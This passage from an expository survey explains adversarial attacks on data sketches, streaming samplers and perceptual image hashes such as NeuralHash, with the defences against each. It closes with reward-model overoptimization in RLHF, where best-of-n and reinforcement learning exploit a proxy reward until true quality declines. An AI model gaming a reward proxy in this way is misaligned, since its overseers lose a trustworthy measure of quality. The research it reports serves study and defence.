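3. Check the answers against the known values of w. If too many are wrong, stop, because the attack has succeeded.
4. Otherwise, multiply each noise vector by its answer and add up the results. Move some of the noise variance into the direction of this sum, keeping the total fixed, and start a new round.

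The small matrix shows why this works. Put the signal in the third coordinate, whose column is (1, 1), and the noise in the first two. Noise of (1, 1) then changes the sketch exactly as a signal of 1 does, and the responder can't tell them apart because they differ by the invisible direction (1, 1, −1). The total amount of noise is nearly constant, so the length of a vector depends on w, and an accurate responder has to estimate w from the sketch. It will overestimate w when the noise happens to resemble the signal. "Long" answers therefore tend to go with noise in the direction (1, 1), and the sum in step 4 points partly in that direction. As the attacker moves more of the noise into that direction, the sketches for low and high signals overlap until no rule can separate them, although the lengths of the vectors still differ.

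A responder could protect the direction by answering inaccurately, but then the attack ends at step 3. It could also let its answers depend on parts of the sketch that carry no information about w, which creates misleading correlations. Cohen and Stemmer prove that this second strategy delays the attack but doesn't stop it. At a fixed accuracy, about k log k rounds are enough, each with a number of queries proportional to k. About log k rounds are enough against a responder that always uses the best estimate of w, even if it then rounds the estimate or adds noise. The attack succeeds with at least 90% probability, and the share of wrong answers in the final round can be as close to one half as the attacker likes. No attack can force a larger share, since a responder that tosses a coin is wrong at most half the time on average.

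### How many queries a sketch survives

The simplest defence is to use fresh randomness for every query. The system divides the k rows into independent blocks, each a small sketch, and discards a block once it has answered a query. What an attacker learns about one block doesn't help against the next. But the system can't answer more queries than it has blocks, and it must keep every block up to date from the start because it can't later sketch data it never stored.

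A better defence uses all the blocks for every query and hides what each one contributed. It relies on differential privacy, which Thresholdout uses to limit what answers reveal about single records, to limit what they reveal about single blocks. The system returns a noisy median of the blocks' estimates, which hardly depends on any one of them. Ahmadian and Cohen (2024), in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, credit the method to Avinatan Hassidim and colleagues. The method lets N blocks answer about N² queries, the same quadratic growth as in the results on reusing a holdout set.

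The table compares these defences for a sketch with 10,000 rows and a permitted error of 10%, which requires blocks of about 100 rows. Except in the table's first row, the numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates that ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

| How the system answers | Growth with k | Queries with 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Any usual estimate, queries fixed in advance | exponential | 10^40 |
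| A fresh block for each adaptive query | k | 100 |
| A noisy median of all the blocks | k² | 10,000 |
| Upper limit for any rule under the covariance attack | k² | 1,000,000 |

Cohen and Stemmer's main result is the upper limit, which applies to a responder that has A, the attack and the full history of the interaction. Before each query, the responder also receives the distribution from which the attacker will draw, and it can change its rule after every answer. Only the random draw itself is hidden until it has answered. If even this responder fails after about k² queries, no practical rule for the same sketch can do substantially better. An earlier attack by Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) also needed about k² queries, but it could end with an input that would defeat the theoretically best estimator while the actual responder had made no mistakes.

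Requiring higher accuracy makes a sketch easier to attack. For a relative error α, the limit is of order α²k² queries, so allowing 1% error instead of 10% reduces it from a million queries to 10,000. The known noisy-median defence guarantees only about α⁴k² queries, which is why the last two rows of the table differ by a factor of 100. Cohen and Stemmer partly close this gap. A responder given the mean and covariance of the noise can withstand about α²k² queries from their family of attacks. A responder that stores earlier queries can do so without this information if k is at least about 1/α⁴. Cohen and Stemmer leave open whether a responder with neither advantage can do the same.

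The result concerns growth rates, and its constants are large. In the proof, each round of the main attack takes at least 1,920 queries per row of the sketch, or nearly two million for a sketch with 1,000 rows. The theorem covers only estimates of Euclidean length, and only when the input vectors have more than 40 times as many entries as the sketch has rows. Its main limitation is that it assumes the matrix stays fixed. Some recent algorithms refresh their summaries as the stream changes and stay accurate for longer under attack, but they don't provide a common sketch that separate systems can each compute and then combine.

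### Frequent items and distinct elements

Widely used sketches are much easier to attack when used with their usual estimators. CountSketch finds heavy hitters, the entries of a vector that are large compared with the rest, such as the addresses that send the most requests. In each row of the sketch, one hash function assigns every entry to a bucket and another gives it a sign of +1 or −1. Each bucket stores the sum of its signed values. To estimate an entry, the usual estimator multiplies the sum in its bucket by its sign in each row, then takes the median over the rows. Other entries in the same buckets add noise, which mostly cancels because their signs are random.

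*On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that makes the sketch miss the largest entry in a vector. Suppose the sketch always reports ten entries. The attacker sends vectors with nine very large entries, two equal medium-sized ones and a random tail of small values, so the sketch can report only one of the medium entries. The attacker saves the tail whenever the sketch leaves out the first medium entry, because that tail has probably made the entry look smaller than it is. The final query makes this entry by far the largest and adds all the saved tails. Their combined bias grows in proportion to the number of tails, while their noise grows only with the square root of that number, so with enough tails the sketch misses the entry.

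In simulations with r rows, the bias became as large as the noise after about 5r queries, or 500 for 100 rows. Only the final query is adaptive, so an attacker might be able to collect what the attack needs from ordinary traffic, though the attack relies on near-ties between two entries.

The same paper presents a more robust estimator, which evaluates an entry by whether its buckets agree in sign and adds noise to protect the randomness in each bucket rather than in whole copies of the sketch. For m adaptive queries and k heavy hitters, it needs a sketch of size about √m · k, compared with √m · k^1.5 for the generic privacy method. With 100 heavy hitters, the sketch is about ten times smaller. The noise is necessary because Cohen and colleagues can also break the version without it.

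HyperLogLog, the most widely used sketch for counting distinct elements, isn't linear but has a similar weakness. A hash function gives each visitor to a website a random number between 0 and 1, always the same one for the same visitor. If the smallest number so far is about 0.001, the site has probably had around 1,000 different visitors, however often each one came back. An estimate from a single minimum is imprecise, so the sketch divides the visitors at random into k groups and keeps a rounded version of each group's minimum. With 416 groups, the typical error is about 5%. Many different sets of visitors produce the same sketch here too. If a site has had 5,000 visitors, for example, the 416 or fewer whose numbers are the group minima would produce the same sketch on their own.

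To find these visitors, Ahmadian and Cohen repeatedly query random halves of a fixed set and score each element by the estimates for the halves that contained it. Elements that hold minima tend to appear in halves with high estimates, so they tend to score highly. The sketch greatly overestimates the size of a set made up of high-scoring elements and greatly underestimates the size of a set made up of low-scoring ones. They tested this on a standard implementation with k between 64 and 2,048. With 4k queries (256 to 8,192), they consistently produced sets that the sketch overestimated or underestimated by 40%. Earlier attacks, by Reviriego and Ting (2020) and by Paterson and Raynal (2021), inserted elements one at a time to see which changed the estimate, and needed many queries that depended on each other.

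A rough calculation shows why the number of queries grows in proportion to k. An element that holds one of the k minima changes the estimate by a fraction of about 1/k, while the chance variation in the estimate is about 1/√k. Averaging over r queries reduces the chance variation to about 1/√(kr), which is smaller than 1/k once r exceeds k.

The responder can reveal less by answering only whether the number of elements is above or below a threshold. An element that holds a minimum then changes the probability of the answer by about 1/k on average, while the average of r yes-or-no answers varies by about 1/√r, so the attacker needs about k² queries. Ahmadian and Cohen prove that this many queries, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to defeat any estimator for the known sketches of this type. Their attack finds a small set that holds nearly all the minima. Adding this set to a stream of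 traffic makes the sketch almost independent of everything else in the stream, so no estimator can recover the true count.

Fresh copies are an awkward defence here because two sketches can be merged only if they use the same hash functions, so a company usually fixes these across its whole system. As Cohen and Stemmer summarise it, the robust estimator of Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer (2025) keeps the sketch fixed but applies the quadratic limit to the number of queries any one element takes part in, rather than the total number of queries. A system can then answer far more than k² queries if each involves mostly different elements. The attacks above reuse the same elements throughout, so they would soon reach the limit.

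### Samples that an adversary can watch

A system can also keep a random sample of the data itself. In Bernoulli sampling, it keeps each arriving element with a fixed probability p. In reservoir sampling, it keeps the first k elements, then stores the i-th arrival with probability k/i in place of a random element of the sample, so the sample size stays at k. Some systems sample implicitly. For example, a database that assigns each incoming query to one of ten servers at random gives every server a Bernoulli sample of the queries with p = 0.1.

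In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) study sampling from a stream when an adversary sees the sample after every step and uses it to choose the next element. They call a sample representative if, for every set R in a given collection, the share of sampled elements in R is within ε of the share in the whole stream. For estimating medians and other quantiles, the natural collection contains, for each b, the set of numbers less than or equal to b.

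If the stream is fixed in advance, the sample size needed depends on the collection's VC dimension d, the largest number of points from which the sets can pick out every possible subset. A sample of size proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is then representative with probability 1 − δ. For the sets "at most b", which are used for quantiles, d is 1 because they can include or exclude any single point but can't include the larger of two points without the smaller. A small sample is therefore enough for quantiles.

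An adversary who sees which elements the sampler keeps can make such a sample unrepresentative. The adversary starts with the range from 0 to 1 and submits its midpoint, 0.5. If the sampler keeps an element, the adversary narrows the range to the part above it, and otherwise to the part below, then submits the new midpoint. Suppose the sampler rejects 0.5, keeps 0.25 and rejects 0.375. The next element is then 0.3125, which is larger than everything in the sample and smaller than everything outside it. This remains true at every step, so a Bernoulli sample always consists of the smallest elements of the stream. If it holds 100 elements from a stream of 1,000, its median is around the 5th percentile of the stream. Reservoir sampling does almost as badly. A reservoir that holds 1,000 elements at a time stores about 7,900 different elements over a stream of a million, and the final sample comes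 entirely from the smallest 7,900 elements of the stream.

The attack needs extremely precise numbers, because halving the range a thousand times takes a thousand binary digits and an ordinary 64-bit number has only 64. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev improve the attack by splitting the range unequally, so that it shrinks only slightly when the sampler rejects an element, as it usually does. If the sampler keeps each element with probability p = 0.1, an attack with 1,000 elements then takes about 470 binary digits on average, which is still far more than 64.

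They also prove that this need for precision is unavoidable if the sample is big enough. Reservoir sampling withstands every adversary, with probability 1 − δ, if

k ≥ 2(ln|R| + ln(2/δ))/ε²,

where |R| is the number of sets in the collection. The logarithm of this number takes the place of the VC dimension. For 64-bit numbers, there are 2^64 sets of the form "at most b", and ln|R| is about 44.4. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a sample of about 39,700 elements is therefore enough, however long the stream. For a single set, about 4,200 would do, and for 128-bit numbers about 75,000. The dependence on ln|R| is nearly necessary, since the improved attack defeats reservoirs smaller than about ln|R|/ln n for a stream of n elements.

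The proof starts with one fixed set, such as the numbers at most b with b = 500. Suppose Bernoulli sampling with p = 0.1 runs on a stream of 1,000 elements, so the sample should contain about 100. Each time the adversary submits a number up to 500, the sampler rejects it with probability 0.9, and the set's share in the sample falls by 0.001 relative to its share in the stream. With probability 0.1 the sampler keeps the number, and the relative share rises by 0.009. The expected change is zero whatever the adversary has seen, because the sampler tosses the coin only after the number arrives. No strategy can therefore make the gap drift in a chosen direction, and large gaps are rare. The union bound then adds up the failure probabilities for all |R| sets, which gives the logarithm. The halving attack avoids this limit by letting the coin tosses determine b, which is settled only at the end,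 and it works only if b has enormously many possible values.

Counting the sets can overstate how large a sample must be. In *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) replace ln|R| with the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible guesser, who predicts for one point after another whether it belongs to an unknown set from the collection. For "at most b" with 64-bit numbers, the dimension is 64, because the adversary can conduct a binary search, so the required sample size changes little. But for sets that contain just one number each, which are needed to find frequent items, it is only 1, because a guesser who says "no" until the first mistake then knows the set. The sample needed to find frequent items therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of possible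 items, even under attack. Alon and colleagues also prove that no fixed sample size is safe if the Littlestone dimension is infinite, as it is for "at most b" with real numbers of unlimited precision.

### Fresh coins at every step

Samplers resist attack better than linear sketches because they make a new random choice for each element, whereas a linear sketch depends on a matrix that the attacker can gradually learn. But a sampler's past random choices still affect its current sample, and the halving attack exploits this. The Meyerson sketch, a simple method for summarising a stream of points by a few centres, has the same strength and weakness. When a point arrives at distance d from the nearest centre, the sketch makes it a new centre with probability d/f, or with certainty if d exceeds f, where f is the penalty for opening a centre. Otherwise it assigns the point to the nearest centre,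 with a penalty of d. The sketch stores only the centres, and in many applications whoever generates the stream can see them.

In *Tight Bounds on the Cost of Adaptivity for the Meyerson Sketch*, Cohen, Gribelyuk and colleagues (2026) measure how much an adversary gains by choosing points adaptively. They compare the expected cost of the attacked run with that of a replay, in which the sketch processes the same points with new random choices. This separates the effect of adaptivity from the difficulty of the points. The two expected costs differ by at most a factor of order log Δ/log log Δ, where Δ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between points. The factor doesn't depend on the length of the stream, and some adversaries achieve it.

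The adversary does the most damage with points that are far from every centre in the attacked run but close to a centre w in the replay. Such a point will probably become a new centre in the attacked run, at some distance r from w. The attacked run then has a centre near w, so the next harmful point near w must be less than r/2 from w. The distance at least halves each time, so if Δ is a million, this can happen only about 20 times for each centre of the replay (2^20 is about a million). A more careful choice of what counts as "far" gives the slightly smaller factor in the theorem.

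The guarantee covers the total cost and the number of centres, but not the cost of assigning points to them. The adversary can raise the assignment cost by a factor of order Δ, and this increase is hidden in the total when most of the cost comes from opening centres.

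## Image fingerprints and deliberate collisions

Online services can check uploaded pictures against a list of known illegal images without keeping copies of those images. They instead store a perceptual hash of each one, a short fingerprint that should stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Matching hashes are a proxy for two files showing the same picture. A collision, in which different pictures have matching hashes, can therefore make a harmless photograph look like a listed one. Attackers have to infer a data sketch's hidden randomness from its outputs, but they can examine the hash function directly if the fingerprinting program runs on people's phones.

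### Why similar pictures need similar hashes

Changing one pixel of a picture flips about half of the 256 bits in a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding one should take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make. An attacker can't approach a collision gradually, because failed attempts give no clue about what to try next.

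A cryptographic hash is useless for recognising copies of a picture, since saving the picture again changes the hash. A perceptual hash has to change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* explains that an optimiser can use this to reach a target hash through a series of changes to the picture, each bringing its hash closer to the target. Similarly, a combination lock with four ten-digit wheels has 10,000 settings, but if each wheel clicks at the right digit, 40 tries are enough to open it. The author is unsure whether anyone can design a perceptual hash without this weakness.

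Researchers knew about deliberate collisions before Apple made the problem widely known. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) describes attempts to create exact collisions and identifies exploitable weak points in each step of an image-hashing algorithm.

### How NeuralHash works

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against a database of hashes of known child sexual abuse material. Child safety organisations, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, would supply the hashes. Apple's perceptual hash, NeuralHash, has 96 bits. Bhatia and Meng (2022) describe its two steps in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*. A neural network first reduces the picture to a vector of 128 numbers. The program then multiplies this vector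 by a random matrix to get 96 weighted sums, and records a 1 for each positive sum and a 0 for the rest.

Each row of the matrix defines a hyperplane that cuts the 128-dimensional space in two, and the row's bit shows which side the vector is on. In two dimensions, the hyperplanes are lines. With the rows (1, 0), (1, −2) and (−1, 1), the vector (3, 1) has the sums 3, 1 and −2, so its hash is 110. The vector (100, 1) has the sums 100, 98 and −99, so it has the same hash, and so does every other vector in the same wedge between the lines.

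A random hyperplane separates two vectors with probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two vectors 18 degrees apart therefore differ in about 10 of the 96 bits on average, and two at right angles in about 48. A searcher can use the number of differing bits to estimate the remaining angle.

An attacker with white-box access can use a better signal than a count of bits. Most tiny changes to the picture leave the bits unchanged, and others flip them abruptly, but the 96 sums behind the bits vary smoothly, and the network's gradients show how each pixel affects each sum. A gradient-based attack minimises both how far the sums lie on the wrong side of the hyperplanes for the wanted hash and how much the picture visibly changes. According to Bhatia and Meng, white-box attacks published in 2021 produced collisions with only small amounts of added noise.

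### The events of August 2021

A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found NeuralHash hidden in iOS 14.3, which iPhones were already running, and rebuilt it in Python. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), another user, whom OSNews names as Cory Cornelius, created a collision soon after Ygvar published the code. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) quotes a press report that the collision came only hours later.

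Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one, and that a second, private algorithm on its servers would check any matches before people reviewed them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that he expected the final system to have collisions too. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism of its security and its effect on privacy.

Pictures can also collide without being altered to do so. On 19 August, Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow (2021) reported a search of 1.43 million ImageNet pictures that found 595 collisions, not counting exact duplicates. Most were between copies with small changes, which NeuralHash is supposed to match, but two pairs showed different things: a nail and a ski, and a hatchet and a nematode worm.

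Dwyer's count of over two trillion pairs includes each pair twice, so the rate is about two collisions in one trillion pairs. A random 96-bit hash would have had about a 1 in 10^17 chance of producing even one collision among them. Apple had reported three false matches when it compared 100 million photographs with the real database. The two rates agree if the database held about 15,000 hashes. Dwyer didn't know its size, but thought Apple's figure was probably about right if it held fewer than a million. At his rate, a million hashes would have produced about 65 times as many false matches as Apple found, but two collisions are too few to show whether the rates really differ.

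### Attacks that see only the hashes

Bhatia and Meng asked what an attacker could do without the network's weights. They blended pairs of unrelated pictures in varying proportions and hashed the results with NeuralHash. The share of bits that matched each original changed almost linearly with the proportions of the blend. With an ideal hash, a half-and-half blend would match each original in only about half of the bits, as any unrelated picture would. NeuralHash is instead approximately linear, so an attacker can predict roughly how a mixture of known pictures will hash.

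They used this to search mixtures of 250 pictures for one with a hash close to a given target. Across 150 targets, the best mixtures matched roughly 77 of 96 bits, about six standard deviations above chance. Each search computed about 1,100 hashes, and the best of 1,100 random hashes would match only about 64 bits. The search never found an exact collision.

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They attacked NeuralHash, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ using 100 pictures, with up to about 5,000 queries per picture and a strict limit on visible change. They counted an attack as successful if the new hash differed from the target hash in less than 10% of the bits, about as much as ordinary editing changes a hash. Every attack failed on all three.

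They contrast this with earlier black-box attacks that succeeded in 83% of cases against PhotoDNA and 100% against PDQ. Those attacks used two million queries against PhotoDNA and 600,000 against PDQ, changed the pictures more, and could miss the wanted hash by up to 30% of its bits. Bhatia and Meng's mixtures differ from the wanted hash in about 20% of the bits, so they would pass the looser test and fail the stricter one, which makes the results compatible. Black-box collisions are hard to force with few queries and a strict matching rule, but these results are little evidence about an attacker who has the model.

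### Faces collide without an attacker

*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) changed only the kind of picture, using NeuralHash to hash 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. It found 12 collisions between different-looking pictures, the first after about 70,000 hashes. With an ideal 96-bit hash, the first collision would take about 2^48 (280 trillion) hashes. The same number of pictures without people produced no collisions. Per pair of pictures, collisions were about 300 times as frequent among the faces as Dwyer found in ImageNet.

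NeuralHash produces 96-bit hashes, but for faces it has about as many collisions as a random 31-bit hash. One reason is that some bits are unbalanced. If a bit is 1 for half of all pictures, two random pictures have the same value for it with probability 0.5. If it is 1 for 80% of them, this probability rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For pictures without people, every bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time, but for faces 30 of the 96 bits fell outside this range. This imbalance alone would lower the expected number of hashes before a collision only from 2^48 to 2^43.5. The bits also depend on each other, so many of them repeat information from other bits.

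A longer hash doesn't automatically help. PhotoDNA's hashes have 1,152 bits, and it treats two pictures as the same if the distance between their hashes is below a threshold. Microsoft has not published its threshold, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used two values from earlier research. At 150, they found one false match among the faces, but PhotoDNA missed 24% of the near-identical pictures in the collection. At 175, it missed 18% and produced 32 false matches. Its false-match rate was about what a hash of 34 random bits would give at the first threshold, and 29 at the second.

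Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel contrast this with the official estimate for PhotoDNA, at most one false positive in 50 billion, and call the observed rates many orders of magnitude higher. The gap is small if the official figure refers to single comparisons, because one false match among 202,599 faces is one in about 20 billion pairs. But the requirement agreed for PhotoDNA in 2008 was about misclassifying an image, and a service compares each image with its whole list. At the observed rate, a list of a million faces would produce a false match for about one face photograph in 20,000.

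Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results. Real error rates may be lower, because the collection consists mostly of frontal portraits of celebrities and the researchers had no access to the illegal material. The comparison between faces and other pictures is more reliable. It shows that someone who tests a hash on mixed photographs can badly underestimate collisions among the pictures that matter.

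### What each defence stops

Apple's first protection was a threshold of about 30 matches per account, below which it planned to decrypt nothing (Apple, 2021, *Security Threat Model Review*). It assumed that one photograph in a million would match falsely, over 30 times the rate in its own test, and aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, an account with five million photographs would have five false matches on average. If these occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is about 3 in 100 trillion.

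The threshold works well against unrelated false matches. Even if photographs of faces produce them far more often than Apple assumed, an ordinary collection is very unlikely to contain 30 independent ones. But photographs in a burst have similar hashes, so one false match could become several if the system counts them separately. The threshold is less of an obstacle to a deliberate attacker, because someone who can make one colliding picture can make 30. Its drawback is that the system ignores any account with fewer than 30 matches, even if all of them are real.

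The second hash is meant to guard against this deliberate attacker. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would use a different perceptual hash to compare low-resolution versions of the matching pictures with the database again. Without this hash's code or outputs, the attacker could not compute its gradients or refine an image through repeated queries.

A second hash helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a second hash that is just a cryptographic hash of the first. Its values look completely different, but every collision in the first is also a collision in the second. Two neural networks trained on similar data could share weaknesses less obviously. Dwyer (2021), in *Mitigating the Collision of Apple's CSAM NeuralHash*, proposed OpenAI's image-recognition network CLIP as a second check, but the known colliding pictures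 had been made to fool NeuralHash alone. Pictures optimised against several networks at once would be a harder test. As Educated Guesswork suggests, Apple could have published how often the two hashes fail together, which would give outsiders some evidence of their independence without revealing the second hash.

Human review stops an attacker who wants to get an innocent person reported with harmless-looking pictures. The reviewer judges the picture itself, so even a perfect collision in both hashes doesn't help. Review is the only one of Apple's checks that measures the target directly. It takes staff time, which an attacker can waste on purpose, and it reduces privacy because strangers look at people's photographs. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver told reporters that forged matches would mainly "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images". Errors can also survive review. Leblanc-Albarel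 and Preneel cite Meta's report of a 0.12% false positive rate after appeals in 2024, and warn that people may lose access to their accounts while an appeal is pending.

Keeping the model secret would stop gradient-based attacks, but the model has to be on the phone to run there. Apple also wanted researchers to inspect the code to verify its promises, so secrecy would make it harder to earn public trust. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists ways to delay extraction, such as obfuscated code, protected hardware and replacing the hash function from time to time. It adds that an operator may be unable to convert an existing database to a new hash. Computing the new hashes requires the original pictures, which Apple, for example, doesn't have.

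The database is easier to hide than the model. A forger needs to know at least one hash on the list, and Apple planned to encrypt the copy on each phone. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes a different encrypted system and claims that it makes collision attacks impossible because attackers never see the stored hashes. That claim is too strong if the attacker has the hash function, because anyone who also has a listed picture can calculate its hash, as Educated Guesswork points out about Apple's system. Encryption also can't protect against someone who gets a harmless picture onto the list. Apple's answer was to accept only hashes submitted by organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions.

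Other defences change the hash itself. Bhatia and Meng suggest passing NeuralHash's output through SHA-256. Equal hashes stay equal, but different hashes no longer show how close the original outputs were, so a black-box attacker can't tell whether a change has helped. In their tests, this removed most of the attack's advantage and stopped them from guessing which of ten categories a picture belonged to from its hash alone. An attacker with the model can still read the values NeuralHash computes before SHA-256 is applied, and two faces that already share a hash will still share it.

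SHA-256 also prevents the system from accepting near matches. Ygvar noticed that different devices can produce NeuralHash values a few bits apart for the same picture. In the test on faces, exact matching missed 65% of the near-identical pictures. Madden and colleagues propose instead flipping some of the bits at random so that an attacker can't measure small improvements. Flipping 10% changes about ten bits of a NeuralHash value, so the system must accept near matches, which makes accidental collisions more common. If the flips are new each time, an attacker can also average them out over repeated queries, as with the noisy leaderboard scores.

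Attackers can also alter a listed picture until it no longer matches. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) strengthens existing hashes against this without retraining them. For most hashes, the rate of accidental collisions was already at or near zero and stays there under the paper's method. NeuralHash's rate was 0% both before and after. Given the results for faces, a rate of zero on one set of pictures is weak evidence about the rate on another.

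A more ambitious approach, borrowed from cryptography, is the property-preserving hash. It should give the correct answer to one precisely defined question about two inputs, even when an adversary who knows the function chooses the inputs. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) applies this to whether two images are within a certain distance of each other, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. This question is much narrower than whether two pictures look the same to a person. Shifting a detailed photograph by a few pixels can change most of the pixel values and make the distance large, though a viewer would hardly notice.

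## Reward models trained on a sample of human preferences

A reward model reduces a language model's answer to a single score. Developers fit the reward model to a sample of human choices between answers, then use its scores to select answers or train the language model. The annotators who make these choices see only a tiny share of the answers that optimisation can reach.

### From pairwise choices to a score

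An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The usual statistical description of these choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden reward r. In the form used by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the annotator prefers answer i to answer j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/β)),

where a larger β means noisier choices. If β is 1, the annotator prefers an answer that is one point better 73% of the time, and one that is three points better 95% of the time.

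The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output for the score. Training adjusts it so that the formula gives the recorded choices a high probability. If the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, that choice gets a probability of 88% and training changes the model little. If the chosen answer scores two points below, the probability is 12% and training changes the model much more. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

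Developers can use the scores for best-of-n selection or for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to human choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### How far best-of-n moves the outputs

KL divergence measures how far either method has moved the outputs. If Q(x) is the probability of output x before optimisation and P(x) its probability afterwards, the divergence is

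KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)).

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose a model starts giving only answers from a set whose total probability used to be 1/16. If the answers' relative frequencies stay the same, each becomes 16 times as likely, and the divergence is log 16, or about 2.8 nats.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n, provided no outputs tie. Give each output a rank u, the share of ordinary outputs that score lower. A single random output is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, so the density of its rank is 1. The best of n outputs ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Selection therefore makes an output of rank u exactly n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives

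KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u has an average of −1/n under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-16 thus moves the outputs by about 1.8 nats and best-of-1,000 by about 5.9.

The formula is an upper bound if outputs can tie, as when a model often gives the same short answer. If a random number attached to each output breaks ties, the formula is exact for the pairs of output and number, and discarding the number cannot increase the divergence. With two equally likely outputs, best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, so the divergence is about log 2, or 0.7 nats, whereas the formula gives 1.8.

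The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so strong optimisation with best-of-n takes a lot of computation. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach 10 nats.

### Measuring the decline with a gold model

Measuring how true quality changes during optimisation would take many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the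 rest. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-n selected these answers:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
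| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold scores for a single question jump about, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves. With d = √KL and the starting score set to zero, the gold score was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method (this β is unrelated to the noise in the Bradley–Terry model). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

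The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, with a gold score of α²/4β. (α/2β is the distance at the peak, though a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) The score returns to its starting level at twice this distance, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers per prompt, and the gain disappears at 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers. Best-of-n can easily go past its peak, but it would rarely lose all its gain. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly after that.

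Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher gold score at its peak.

More preference data and larger reward models both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a prediction loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, so the benefit came from new comparisons, not longer training. As reward models grew, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. A larger language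 model, with 6 billion parameters, started from a better level and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues explain the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's types of Goodhart effect. Selecting for noise in the proxy (the regressional type) would only slow the rise of the gold score, so they attribute its decline mainly to the extremal type. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where this is true.

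The gold model makes these measurements possible, but it is also a proxy for human judgement. In the table, it scores the pothole above the sponge, though the sponge is surely the better answer to the riddle. The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not the gold model's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues also excluded deliberate manipulation, because they considered their models too weak for it, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

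### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to Aouad and colleagues, the paper found that performance still rises at first and then falls.

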